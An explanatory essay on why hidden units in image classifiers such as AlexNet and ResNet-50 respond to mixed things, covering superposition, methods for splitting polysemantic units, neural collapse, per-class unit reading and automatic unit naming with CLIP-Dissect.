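Suppose the weighted sums in a two-unit layer are (1, −1) before the rectifier, which turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the sums 45 degrees clockwise, they become (0, −1.41), and the rectifier turns them into (0, 0), from which no later layer can recover the signal. Without a rectifier, the next layer could compensate for any rotation, so training would not favor one set of axes over another. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses the term "privileged basis" for a layer in which something encourages features to line up with units. Dropout, which randomly sets units to zero independently of one another,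 should have a similar effect in fc6 and fc7.

This is compatible with the rotation test. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations after the rectifier and rotated them back before the next layer, so the network computed exactly what it had before. But the rectifier can influence which arrangement training produces.

But it only encourages alignment. The loss depends on the output probabilities and doesn't penalize a hidden unit for responding to two things if the later layers can separate them.

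Describing a layer by directions also has a weakness, because a direction's effect on the rest of the network can depend on how strong the activation is. In the example, C at half strength produces (0.35, 0.35), which is the same direction, but c = max(0, 0.7 − 1) = 0, so the unit that should detect C does not activate. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes the general problem that scaling a layer's activations can switch units in later layers on or off.

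### Storing more features than units

The best-known explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, along directions that overlap. Three features can't each have their own unit in a two-unit layer, so at least one unit has to respond to more than one of them.

*Toy Models of Superposition* studies this in a very small network. It compresses a list of n features, x, into m hidden numbers and then tries to restore the list:

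h = Wx

y = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

In one experiment, a network with five hidden dimensions was trained on 20 features, each 0.7 times as important to the loss as the one before. When most features were present most of the time, the network represented only the five most important, each in its own direction. As features became rarer, it represented more of them. At first, the most important features kept their own dimensions, while the others were stored two to a dimension, pointing in opposite directions. When features were very rare, all of them shared dimensions with other features.

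An example with two features shows why rarity matters. Each feature is independently present with probability p, and its value is 1 when present and 0 when absent. A network with only one hidden number and no biases can use that number for feature 1 alone. It then misses feature 2 whenever feature 2 is present, so its average squared error is p. The network can instead store h = x_1 − x_2 and read feature 1 from max(0, h) and feature 2 from max(0, −h). This works perfectly unless both features are present. They then cancel out and the network misses both, so its average squared error is 2p². Sharing gives a lower error when 2p² < p, or p < 1/2. If each feature is present in one photograph out of 100, sharing reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

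*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists three properties that the toy model assumes: features are rare, there are many more of them than units, and some are more important than others. The third may not be necessary, because superposition still appears in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), where all features are equally important. That paper also states that a network with m hidden numbers can represent at most m features in directions that are all at right angles, so if it represents more than m, some directions must overlap.

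It is hard to say whether fc6 is in the second situation. Only about 16% of its units are active for a typical image, which fits the idea that features are rare, but nobody knows how many features its 4,096 units represent. The toy network also differs from fc6 in that its hidden numbers can be negative, which lets a pair of features share one of them. An fc6 unit can't output a negative number, so features would have to overlap in some other way, such as the way C overlaps with A and B.

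### Mixed units without a shortage

A unit can be polysemantic even in a network wide enough to give every feature its own direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes work by Lecomte and others that found such units. The random starting weights can favour the same unit for several features, and noise during training, or training that encourages sparse activity, can then keep those features on that unit.

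Such accidents could be common. If each of 1,000 features picked one of 4,096 units at random, we would expect about 122 pairs of features to share a unit, even though more than three quarters of the units would have no feature. Training doesn't assign features at random, but the calculation shows that features can share units even when many units are unused. According to the survey, mixed responses alone don't reveal their cause. To show that a layer represents more features than it has units, one would have to recover that many features from it.

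Another possible cause is redundancy, which dropout may encourage. Directions can also mix concepts. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) examines directions found by training a classifier to recognize a concept from a layer's activations. The direction for "red" also encoded the absence of green and blue. Because the network had more units than there were concepts, the paper attributes the mixing to the colours being mutually exclusive rather than to a shortage of units.

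The clearest case of polysemantic units without superposition comes from QPM, a classifier built to be readable. QPM scores each class by adding up at most five hidden features, so the weights between features and classes are all 0 or 1. Such weights can't subtract one unit from another, which was necessary to separate A from C in the two-unit example. Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MonoQPM* that this restriction rules out superposition in QPM's final features, yet they found polysemantic features in every architecture they tried.

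To make mixed features easy to spot, the researchers trained the model on both bird species and car models, which should have little in common. Some features responded to both birds and cars. The researchers then split each feature according to which rectifiers inside the network let a signal through when the feature was active. This separated every mixed feature into a bird part and a car part.

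They also tested whether the split helped the classifier. A conformal predictor outputs a list of classes that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, so a model that confuses fewer classes can use shorter lists. With an 88% guarantee on ImageNet, splitting reduced the lists to 66% of their original length. This is evidence that the parts differ in ways that help distinguish classes, and not only in how they look to people.

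This shows that features can be mixed without overlapping directions. But a shortage of units could still be the underlying cause, because QPM has fewer features than classes by design.

### Holding several things in mind

Psychologists have argued about single units and distributed patterns for longer than computer scientists have, and one of their arguments predicts when a network should give each item its own unit. It starts from what happens when two patterns are active at once. Suppose a network represents four words with four units:

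| Word | Pattern |
|---|---|
| cat | 1 1 0 0 |
| dog | 0 0 1 1 |
| cow | 1 0 1 0 |
| pig | 0 1 0 1 |

Each word's pattern is clear by itself. But "cat" and "dog" together activate all four units, and so do "cow" and "pig". If a network has to remember one of these pairs, the active units don't show which pair it is. This ambiguity is called the superposition catastrophe. With one unit per word, the same four units could represent any combination of the four words unambiguously.

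This would explain why the recurrent networks that Bowers and others studied in 2014 developed localist units only when they had to hold several words in memory at once. Gale and colleagues show one such unit from this line of work, which was more active for every word containing the letter "j" than for any word without it. An image classifier gives one answer per photograph, so by this argument it does not need localist units.

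The superposition catastrophe is a confusion between items that are active together, and it can happen even when there are enough units, as with the four words. It differs from superposition, which is a way of storing more features than there are units, but it is what goes wrong with superposition when features aren't rare. When A and B occur together in the two-unit example, the result looks like C for the same reason that "cat" and "dog" look like "cow" and "pig". Both theories therefore predict that things that often occur together should get separate units, or at least directions that don't interfere.

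The psychological argument is convincing for whole classes but less so for the features that hidden units are likely to detect. A classifier never has to report a leopard and a school bus together, but a single photograph of a leopard contains fur, spots, whiskers and grass, and fc6 has to represent all of them at once. So we would expect separate units for features that often appear together, and shared units for those that rarely do, such as a beak and a car mirror. The turtle with goggles doesn't fit this very well, since turtles and divers both appear in underwater photographs. The bells and trucks that also activate unit 22 fit it better.

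### Splitting a unit into parts

If a unit combines unrelated things, it should be possible to separate them. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, using a late convolutional layer of Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They took the 100 photographs that activated a unit most, grouped them by the activations of all 2,048 units in the layer, and averaged the activations in each group to get a direction. For unit 35, which responded to both apples and sports, this method produced a separate direction for each.

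Eight people then looked at images for directions from the first eight units. They always picked out the image that didn't belong, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. The test was very small, with four questions about which image didn't belong and six about the labels.

Unit 1 in the same layer responds to underwater scenes, some of them with scuba divers. One setting of the grouping method splits what it detects into two concepts, divers and general underwater scenery, while a looser setting leaves it as one. The number of concepts a unit detects therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides them.

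Grouping photographs by the activations of a whole layer has the same weakness as the facet maps for fc6, because the groups may reflect differences that don't matter to the unit. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, avoid this by grouping them according to what made the unit fire. For each input x_i to the unit, they calculate its contribution to the activation a:

R_i = x_i ∂a/∂x_i

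For an active unit that computes an ordinary weighted sum, the contribution of input i is w_i x_i. For example, a unit might have a weight of 3 on a fur filter, 3 on a filter for maze-like patterns and 0 on a grass filter. A dog on a lawn might produce inputs of 2, 0 and 5, and a maze might produce 0, 2 and 0. The unit's activation is 6 both times, but the contributions are (6, 0, 0) for the dog and (0, 6, 0) for the maze. The grass contributes nothing because its weight is 0. PURE reports a real unit of this kind, which responds to long-haired dogs and mazes.

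Dreyer and colleagues applied the method to the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. They used a separate image model to measure how similar each unit's top images look, and estimated that a few hundred of the 2,048 units are clearly polysemantic and that most of the others respond to one fairly uniform thing. O'Mahony and colleagues, however, found some mixing in most of the units they analysed. The two groups studied different networks and used different standards, so neither result establishes the rate for hidden units in general.

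Dividing any set of images into smaller groups tends to make each group more uniform, so a tidy split doesn't prove that the unit was mixed. The comparison between PURE and grouping by activations is more informative, because PURE separated the images more cleanly when both made the same number of groups. Even so, images in separate groups can still share a feature that the unit responds to. For example, one ResNet-50 unit's top images show toy windmills and dogs, which the image model sorts into two groups, but the unit seems to respond to the triangles in both the windmills and the dogs' ears. This is the same kind of explanation as the round outline for unit 22.

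The method in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) replaces a unit with new ones, whereas PURE sorts the unit's images and leaves the network unchanged. Unit 1660 in the same ResNet-50 layer responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, and largely different inputs drive the two responses. The researchers made two copies of the unit, then removed the inputs that mainly drive the cauliflower response from one and those that mainly drive the clock response from the other. They subtract a third copy to correct for the inputs that the two still share, so the network's output doesn't change. They did this for every unit in the layer that met their definition of polysemantic. On average, the copy meant for a class responded to it at 114% or 125% of the original unit's level, and the other copy responded at −9% or −21%. The method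 needs class labels and handles two concepts at a time.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, remove both restrictions. They group the contributions without using labels, let the grouping method decide how many groups there are, and divide the unit's weights among as many subunits. Whatever the division, the weights for each input still add up to the original weight:

Σ_c w_i^(c) = w_i

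The subunits' activations therefore add up exactly to the original activation. In the dog-and-maze example, one subunit would get the weight on fur and the other would get the weight on maze patterns.

Bağcı and colleagues tested this on a layer of DINOv2 whose units each receive 3,072 inputs. They scored the similarity of the images that activate a unit most strongly on a scale from 0 to 100. The score rose from 36.2 to 64.9, while classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The best sparse autoencoder in the comparison reached 56.9 and lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points. They also measured how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on all images, and the average correlation rose from about 0.10 to 0.34. This is a large improvement, but a single concept still doesn't explain most of the variation in a typical subunit's activity.

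All of these methods start from one unit, so they work better when a unit holds several features than when one feature is spread over many units. In the second case, splitting every unit would produce fragments of the same feature throughout the layer, and Bağcı and colleagues list such duplicates among DUNE's limitations. Examining every unit closely also takes a lot of work, so *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) proposes a score for finding the most promising units first.

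Calculating contributions doesn't require an activation map, so the method would work for a unit in fc6. For unit 22, one could compare which conv5 outputs contribute when the photograph shows a diver, a bell or a truck. If the same few filters were responsible each time, the unit would probably be detecting something simple that all these objects share, such as a round outline. If the filters differed for each object, the unit would more likely be a real mixture.

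## What difficulty do a thousand output classes add?

Grouping a unit's images by contribution shows which inputs make it fire. Its outgoing weights provide more clues. Each fc7 unit has 1,000 of them, one per class, and the labels can influence the unit during training only through these weights. If the unit helps with many classes at once, there may be no simple description of what it detects.

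### How the classes train a hidden unit

If the activation h_j of an fc7 unit rises slightly, logit k changes by w_kj times as much, where w_kj is the weight from unit j to class k. Multiplying each change by the error at that output unit, p_k − y_k, and adding up the results gives the total effect on the loss:

∂L/∂h_j = Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_kj

When this sum is negative, a higher activation would lower the loss, so training adjusts the unit's incoming weights to make it respond more strongly to that photograph. When the sum is positive, training makes it respond less.

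Imagine a classifier with four classes and a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are 0.9 for husky, 0.8 for wolf, 0.7 for snowplough and −0.6 for beach wagon (an estate car). For some photograph, the classifier predicts these classes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. If the label is "husky", the sum is

(0.5 − 1)(0.9) + (0.3)(0.8) + (0.1)(0.7) + (0.1)(−0.6) = −0.20

The table shows the result for each possible label, with the same predictions.

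| Label | Sum | Effect on the unit's activation |
|---|---|---|
| husky | −0.20 | up |
| wolf | −0.10 | up |
| snowplough | 0.00 | none |
| beach wagon | +1.30 | down |

The zero for snowplough may be surprising, since the unit has a large positive weight for that class. It makes more sense when the sum is rewritten as

Σ_k p_k w_kj − w_tj

where t is the true class. The first term is the average of the unit's outgoing weights, weighted by the predictions, which is 0.70 here. Training raises the activation only if the unit's weight for the true class is above this average. If the classifier had instead given the snowplough photograph probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, mostly mistaking it for a beach wagon, the average would have been −0.05 and the sum −0.75, a strong push upwards.

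Training makes a hidden unit respond to whatever separates the correct class from the classes that the network currently confuses with it. Those classes differ from photograph to photograph, so the unit doesn't learn to recognize any one class.

The outgoing weights change during training as well. The derivative of the loss with respect to w_kj is (p_k − y_k) h_j, so if the unit's activation on the husky photograph is 2, the derivatives are −1.0 for the husky weight and +0.6 for the wolf weight. Training therefore raises the husky weight and lowers the wolf weight, and it is this process, not a choice made in advance, that determines which classes a unit supports.

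### Reading a unit by its outgoing weights

The unit in the example has positive weights to husky, wolf and snowplough and a negative weight to beach wagon. "Snow" and "winter scene" would both be good names for it. "Grey fur" fits husky and wolf, which have the two largest weights, but not snowplough, unless the unit responds to fur and to snowploughs separately. The weights don't show which description is correct, because they show how the unit affects the output and not what activates it.

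With only two classes, the list is much easier to read. The two errors are then equal and opposite, so the training signal becomes

(p_1 − y_1)(w_1j − w_2j)

and a single number, the difference between the two weights, describes the unit's role. In a network that separates leopards from school buses, every unit in the last hidden layer is evidence for one or the other, or for neither. We still wouldn't know whether a "leopard" unit responds to spots or to trees.

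For ImageNet, each fc7 unit has 1,000 outgoing weights, and the whole layer has about 4.1 million. The individual weights are also easy to misread. Only the differences between a unit's outgoing weights matter, because adding the same amount to all of them would raise every logit equally. In the four-class example, the weights relative to their average of 0.45 are 0.45, 0.35, 0.25 and −1.05. The unit's largest effect is therefore to make beach wagons less likely, which someone who read only the highest weights would miss.

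An fc6 unit has no direct weight to any class, because it reaches the output through fc7. For a given photograph, its effective weight for class k is

Σ_j w_kj u_ji

where u_ji is the weight from fc6 unit i to fc7 unit j, and the sum includes only the fc7 units that are active. Suppose an fc6 unit feeds two fc7 units with a weight of 1 each, and those units have weights of 0.9 and −0.9 for husky. When only the first is active, the fc6 unit supports husky. When only the second is active, it counts against husky, and when both are active it has no effect. The real calculation involves up to 4,096 fc7 units, and the resulting list of 1,000 numbers changes with the photograph.

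A hidden unit that has sizeable weights for dozens of classes can still detect a single feature and be easy to name. A unit that detected only snow, for example, would have positive weights for skis, snowmobiles, sledges and several breeds of dog, and negative ones for beach scenes.

### How training spaces the classes

Another approach is to ask how training arranges the classes within the last hidden layer. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 classifiers of three architectures on seven datasets, including ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks classified almost every training photograph correctly. For each class, they averaged the layer's activations and subtracted the average over all photographs. They found four tendencies, which they call neural collapse:

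- Photographs of the same class come to have nearly the same activations.
- The class averages become equally long, with the same angle between every pair.
- The outgoing weights for a class become proportional to that class's average.
- The network comes to choose the class whose average is nearest.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages approaches −1/(C − 1). For three classes the cosine is −0.5, which is an angle of 120 degrees. For 1,000 classes it is about −0.001, so the averages are almost at right angles.

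This pattern doesn't tie any class to a particular unit, because the definition allows any rotation. The table shows two arrangements of three classes in a layer of two units. Each number is a class's average activation on a unit, relative to that unit's overall average.

| Class | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, after rotation | Unit 2, after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
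| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | −1 |

Before the rotation, unit 1 singles out class A. After a 30-degree rotation, unit 2 responds equally to A and B, but the classes are exactly as far apart as before. Papyan and colleagues list better interpretability as a benefit of neural collapse. That seems right for the whole layer, which becomes very regular, but it doesn't hold for single units.

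The rectifier complicates this, because real fc7 activations can't be negative. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses small networks with one hidden layer and finds that the class averages, before anything is subtracted, end up at right angles to one another. Two lists of non-negative numbers can only be at right angles if no position is non-zero in both, so each active unit would be active, on average, for only one class.

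AlexNet's fc7 layer has enough units for complete collapse, about four per class, but it evidently doesn't reach it. Under complete collapse, every photograph of a class would produce the same activation, so even a unit that responded to many classes would be localist for the class that activated it most, barring ties. Gale and colleagues found no localist units in fc7, so the layer must be far from that state. One reason may be that the theory assumes classes are already well separated in the input, and similar breeds of dog are not. AlexNet's use of dropout may be another, since Papyan and colleagues trained their networks without it.

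If activations can be negative, a hidden unit may respond to several classes even when the class averages are at right angles to each other. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) studies a simplified model that treats the activations as free variables and uses squared error as the loss. In that model, the class averages shift from the evenly spaced arrangement towards right angles when training penalizes large output biases more heavily. With negative activations allowed, the right-angled arrangement can be rotated freely, so the class averages need not line up with individual units.

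### More classes than units

Equal spacing is possible only if there are at most d + 1 classes in a layer of d units. Fc7 easily meets this condition, but some later networks don't. *An interpretation of the final fully connected layer* (Siddhartha, 2022) reports that, of two residual networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ResNet-152 has 2,048 units before the output layer and ResNet-18 has only 512.

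When classes outnumber units by more than one, some pairs of classes must be closer together than others. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under certain conditions, the best arrangement keeps each class as far as possible from the region spanned by all the others. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (2023) also extends the theory to this case, using a more general arrangement called a Grassmannian frame. Such a frame exists for any number of classes and units.

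Jiang and colleagues tested which classes end up close together by training a ResNet-18 with only two units in its last hidden layer on photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. The best arrangement places the four classes at 90-degree intervals around a circle, so each class has two neighbours and one opposite. In all five runs, cats and dogs became neighbours. When they forced cats and dogs to opposite sides, accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two arrangements.

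This suggests that crowding doesn't necessarily produce strange mixtures like the goggled turtle. If cats and dogs lie 45 degrees to either side of a unit's axis, the unit responds to both, and "pet" is a reasonable name for it. But if the arrangement turns 45 degrees, the same unit separates one animal from one vehicle and is much harder to name. Similarity between classes influences which ones are neighbours, but the theory doesn't determine how the arrangement is rotated.

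Jiang and colleagues estimate that the number of units needed to keep K classes a given distance apart grows only with the logarithm of K, so a thousand classes need fewer units than one might expect. When they trained versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with fewer and fewer units in the last hidden layer, accuracy fell slowly. The number of classes alone therefore doesn't force fc7 units to be shared. If the layer has too few units, the more likely reason is that each class depends on several features, and the features outnumber the units.

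### Do more classes make units harder to read?

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fc6 and fc7 units look like amalgams because the network uses them to classify many different kinds of image. This explanation is plausible because the training signal adds up errors from every class. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't test it by changing the number of classes, and the other evidence from AlexNet is mixed.

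The version trained on places had about a fifth as many classes and still showed blends, though nobody measured whether they were rarer. In experiments by Agrawal and colleagues, fine-tuning on 20 classes made single fc7 units more selective. The smaller number of classes may not be the reason, because fine-tuning also added training on different photographs and the 20 classes were broader.

How finely the labels divide the world could matter as much as how many there are. In the four-class example, the training signal was −0.20 for a husky and −0.10 for a wolf, so training pushed the unit twice as hard towards huskies. Suppose the two classes are merged into "canine", with an outgoing weight of 0.85 and a predicted probability of 0.8. The sum is then

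(0.8 − 1)(0.85) + (0.1)(0.7) + (0.1)(−0.6) = −0.16

for both animals. Nothing in the labels now encourages the unit to tell them apart. With separate labels for many breeds, units have to pick up small differences in ears, muzzles and coats, and a combination of those may have no everyday name. A unit for dogs in general does.

More classes could also make units easier to interpret. A network that only separates leopards from school buses can use any pattern that happens to differ between them, such as the amount of yellow. A unit that contributes to a hundred classes is more useful if it detects something that recurs across them, such as a wheel or snow. The object detectors that Zhou and colleagues found in the places network fit this argument.

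To separate these effects, someone could train AlexNet twice on the same photographs, once with all 1,000 labels and once with the labels merged into about 50 broad groups. People could then try to name what randomly chosen hidden units in each network respond to. Precision would be a poor measure because each merged class includes more of the photographs, which alone would raise the score. None of the studies described here made this comparison. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of units and measured accuracy and the distance between classes, but not what single units respond to. The claim that a large number of classes makes hidden units hard to interpret therefore rests more on the argument from training than on a direct test.

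### Reading a unit one class at a time

It may be possible to say what a unit does for one class even if nobody can describe the unit as a whole. Unit j in the last hidden layer adds w_kj h_j to the logit for class k, where h_j is the unit's activation and w_kj is its outgoing weight to that class.

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, take all the training photographs that a network assigns to a class and average each unit's contribution (its weight times its activation) over them. A unit with a weight of 0.9 and an average activation of 2 scores 1.8. A unit with a weight of 2 but an average activation of 0.1 scores 0.2, because it is rarely active for that class.

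Singla and Feizi used a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, and looked at the five highest-scoring units for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For each of these 1,160 class-unit pairs, five paid workers saw the five photographs from the class that activated the unit most, with heatmaps and with versions altered to activate the unit further. The workers decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi call a feature "core" for a class if it is always part of the object, and "spurious" if it only tends to appear alongside it. By majority vote, 1,000 pairs were core and 160 were spurious. All five units were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

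To check that these judgements held beyond five photographs, the researchers took the 65 photographs in the class that most strongly activated each spurious unit. New groups of workers compared the top five of these with the bottom five, and for 152 of the 160 pairs, most workers said that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing.

People agreed far more here than they did on AlexNet's hidden units, but the task is much easier. All 65 photographs come from the top 5% of one class, which removes most of the variety that makes a unit like fc6 unit 22 confusing. The researchers also used a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because earlier work had found that the units of such networks are easier to interpret.

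Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the study to all 1,000 classes, pairing each with its top five units. Of the 5,000 pairs, 4,370 were core and 630 were spurious, and 357 classes had at least one spurious unit. Because there were only 2,048 units, some were among the top five for several classes. One of these seems to detect mountains. It is core for the class that covers mountains, and for "valley" and "volcano", but spurious for "alpine ibex", "ski" and "marmot".

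The mountain unit contributes to at least six classes but still has a simple description. Without the photographs, a list of those classes might have suggested that the unit responds to a mixture of landscapes, animals and sports equipment. The unit's role differs between classes, because a mountain is part of the subject in a photograph of a valley but only the usual background in one of an ibex.

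Other units don't have such a simple explanation. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that some units in these studies are core for one class and spurious for another, even though the photographs look quite different. They attribute this to the network having only 2,048 units for 1,000 classes. That is still about two units per class, so the explanation works better if the units have to be shared among features rather than classes.

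Neuhaus and colleagues therefore interpret combinations of units, with a separate set for each class. For each training photograph of a class, they list every unit's contribution to that class's logit, then use PCA to find the combinations along which the photographs differ most. Suppose two units contribute 3 and 1 to the "hummingbird" logit when a photograph shows only the bird, and 5 and 3 when it also shows a bird feeder. Each unit alone accounts for only half of the feeder's effect. If half of the photographs show a feeder, the average logit is 6, ignoring the bias. PCA finds one component that weights both units equally, and it adds 2 to this average when there is a feeder and subtracts 2 when there isn't.

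For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variation and synthesized an image for each. They kept the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigned to the class. One person inspected these for all 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked the results. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes. In the "hummingbird" class, for example, one component picks out bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the training photographs. The researchers also applied their method to the network from the earlier studies. In that network, the top five units for "hummingbird" all responded to similar photographs, and none picked out feeders. The top five components were more varied and included one that did.

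To confirm that such features matter, Neuhaus and colleagues searched about 9 million other photographs for ones that showed only the spurious feature. Four different networks all classified some photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", and some photographs of graffiti as "freight car". Neuhaus and colleagues selected photographs on which the networks agreed, so these examples don't show how often the mistake happens.

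Removing the components shows their effect more clearly. For 100 of the features, the researchers collected 75 photographs that showed the feature without the object. In 63.0% of comparisons, their original network assigned the class a higher probability for a genuine photograph of it than for one of these. When they cancelled the positive contributions of the spurious components, the figure rose to 76.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. The components evidently caused some of the mistakes, though many remained.

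Both methods focus more on evidence for a class than on evidence against it. Siddhartha tries to capture both kinds of evidence by repeatedly dividing a class's weights into positive and negative groups. For "hog", the units in the final positive group were active on the animal, and those in the final negative group were active on parts of a fence. But this is one of only a few examples, and the groups from the intermediate steps were hard to interpret.

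Reading one class at a time is also slow. The 5,000 pairs that Singla and colleagues studied are about 0.25% of the roughly 2 million possible pairs in that layer, and AlexNet's fc7 has twice as many possible pairs. The heatmaps depend on ResNet-50's activation maps, which fc7 units don't have. For fc6, even ranking the units would be more complicated, because a unit's effective weight for a class changes with every photograph.

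## How can a guess about a hidden unit be tested without a label?

Two people looking at the photographs that most activate a hidden unit might disagree about whether it detects mountains or outdoor scenes. For an output unit, the class name would settle the disagreement. Researchers therefore often test a method for describing units on the output layer, where they know the right answers, before applying it to hidden layers.

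### Naming units automatically

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) took this approach with a program that names units. The program uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Training made the two lists similar when the text describes the image.

CLIP-Dissect needs a set of photographs, which don't have to be labelled, and a list of possible names. Oikarinen and Weng mostly used the 20,000 most common English words. The program then works as follows:

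1. For every photograph and every word, multiply CLIP's two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A high total means that the word fits the photograph.
2. Run the photographs through the classifier and record the unit's activation on each one. If the unit has an activation map, take the average over the map.
3. Give the unit the word that best fits the photographs that activate it.

In step 3, a word like "animal" would fit the photographs of a great many units. To correct for this, the program uses a score of the form

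score = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

where B is the set of photographs that activate the unit most, p(t | B) is the probability, according to CLIP, that word t fits all of them, and p(t) is the average of this probability over all the units in the layer. Suppose λ is 1. If "animal" has a probability of 0.25 for this unit and 0.1 on average, it scores log 2.5, or about 0.9. If "sea lion" has 0.16 for this unit but only 0.001 on average, it scores log 160, or about 5.1, and the unit gets the more specific name.

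Oikarinen and Weng consider their method's main limitation to be that it ignores where in the image a unit is active. This doesn't matter for units in fc6 and fc7, which have no activation maps, so the method could name them even though Network Dissection can't.

### Results on the output layer

Oikarinen and Weng tested the program by giving it the 1,000 ImageNet class names to choose from and counting how many output units of a ResNet-50 it named exactly right. The result depended heavily on the photographs used.

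| Photographs | Output units named correctly |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 95.0% |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden (Network Dissection's labelled collection) | 95.4% |
| Broden alone | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures of 100 everyday classes) | 46.2% |

CIFAR-100 contains no dogs or birds, but the program still named 46 of 118 dog-breed units and 22 of 59 bird units correctly. It identified a heron unit from pictures that included dolphins and dinosaurs. Presumably the unit responds a little to anything that looks slightly like a heron, and CLIP rates the same pictures as slightly heron-like.

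### Does success on output units carry over?

The 95% comes from very favourable conditions. The right name was always on the list, and the photographs included 50 of each class. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the class names with the 20,000 common words, the average similarity between the program's name and the true one fell from 0.97 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 means identical. They also chose some settings because they worked best on output units, such as the number of top photographs in one version of the score, which they set to 28. A different number might suit hidden units better.

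The more serious problem is that every output unit has a target that can be named in a word or two, so a program that names output units very well can still fail on a hidden unit that no short name fits. It might well label fc6 unit 22 "underwater" and unit 1199 "Monarch", but each name fits the unit's top photographs much better than the rest of what excites it.

CLIP-Dissect also gives every unit a name, even if none fits. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies the program to vision transformers, therefore discards names whose scores fall below a threshold. This removes the worst guesses, but a high score shows only that the word fits the photographs that activate the unit most.

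Oikarinen and Weng judged the program's description to be a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. They also found indirect support for its names in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. If a hidden unit has a large weight to a class, its name should tend to resemble the name of that class. The correlation between weight and similarity was 0.12 over all 2 million weights and 0.26 over the largest 50,000. The names are therefore better than random, but correlations this low are weak evidence that any particular name is right.

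A harder test could add the activations of two output units, such as "leopard" and "school bus", and treat the sum as a single unit with two known meanings. A method that identified only "leopard" would fail, and its failure rate on such pairs would better indicate how reliable it is on mixed hidden units.

### Does the picture come from the unit or from the generator?

As a control, Nguyen and colleagues trained output units on scrambled, recoloured and blurred photographs. The results are good evidence that the generator's pictures reflect what an output unit learned. The same problem prevents researchers from using this control on a hidden unit, which has no class of its own whose photographs they could alter.

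The researchers attribute incomplete objects to a shortage of training photographs that show the object in a standard view, and their evidence covers more classes than "school bus". In five classes that produced incomplete or oddly placed objects, between 2% and 18% of the photographs showed a standard view, compared with between 19% and 49% in five classes that produced whole objects. The explanation seems broadly right, although "cup" at 18% and "joystick" at 19% are too close for the share alone to explain why their results differed.

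For hidden units, the researchers compared their images with labels people had given the same units after looking at real photographs. The units came from the fifth layer of the network trained on places. The images mostly matched the labels and sometimes added to them. For example, one unit labelled as a detector of TV screens also seemed to respond to the people on the screens.

A separate test is needed to check whether the generator handles mixtures correctly. One could train an output unit on a class made up of two unrelated things, such as turtles and bells. If the images synthesized for that unit showed a turtle with bell-like parts, a blended picture of a hidden unit would suggest that the unit responds to separate things. If some images showed turtles and others showed bells, the goggled turtle would be harder to explain as a mixture.

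### Does the description predict the activations?

Researchers can test a description of a hidden unit by measuring how well it predicts the unit's activations, rather than asking whether it is correct. They don't need a label for the unit, but they do need a way to decide which images fit the description. For this they can use human judgments, an existing set of image labels or another program.

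*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that most existing tests amount to comparing two lists. One contains the unit's activation on each image, and the other records whether the image fits the proposed description. The tests differ mainly in how they compare the lists, and many compare them badly.

The paper's example is a unit that detects pets. There are six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active for the dogs and the cat. The table shows how four descriptions score on three measures.

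| Description | Share of active images that fit | Share of fitting images that are active | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The measure in the second column can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the one in the third column can't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only the overlap, which is Network Dissection's IoU computed by counting images instead of measuring areas, identifies the right description.

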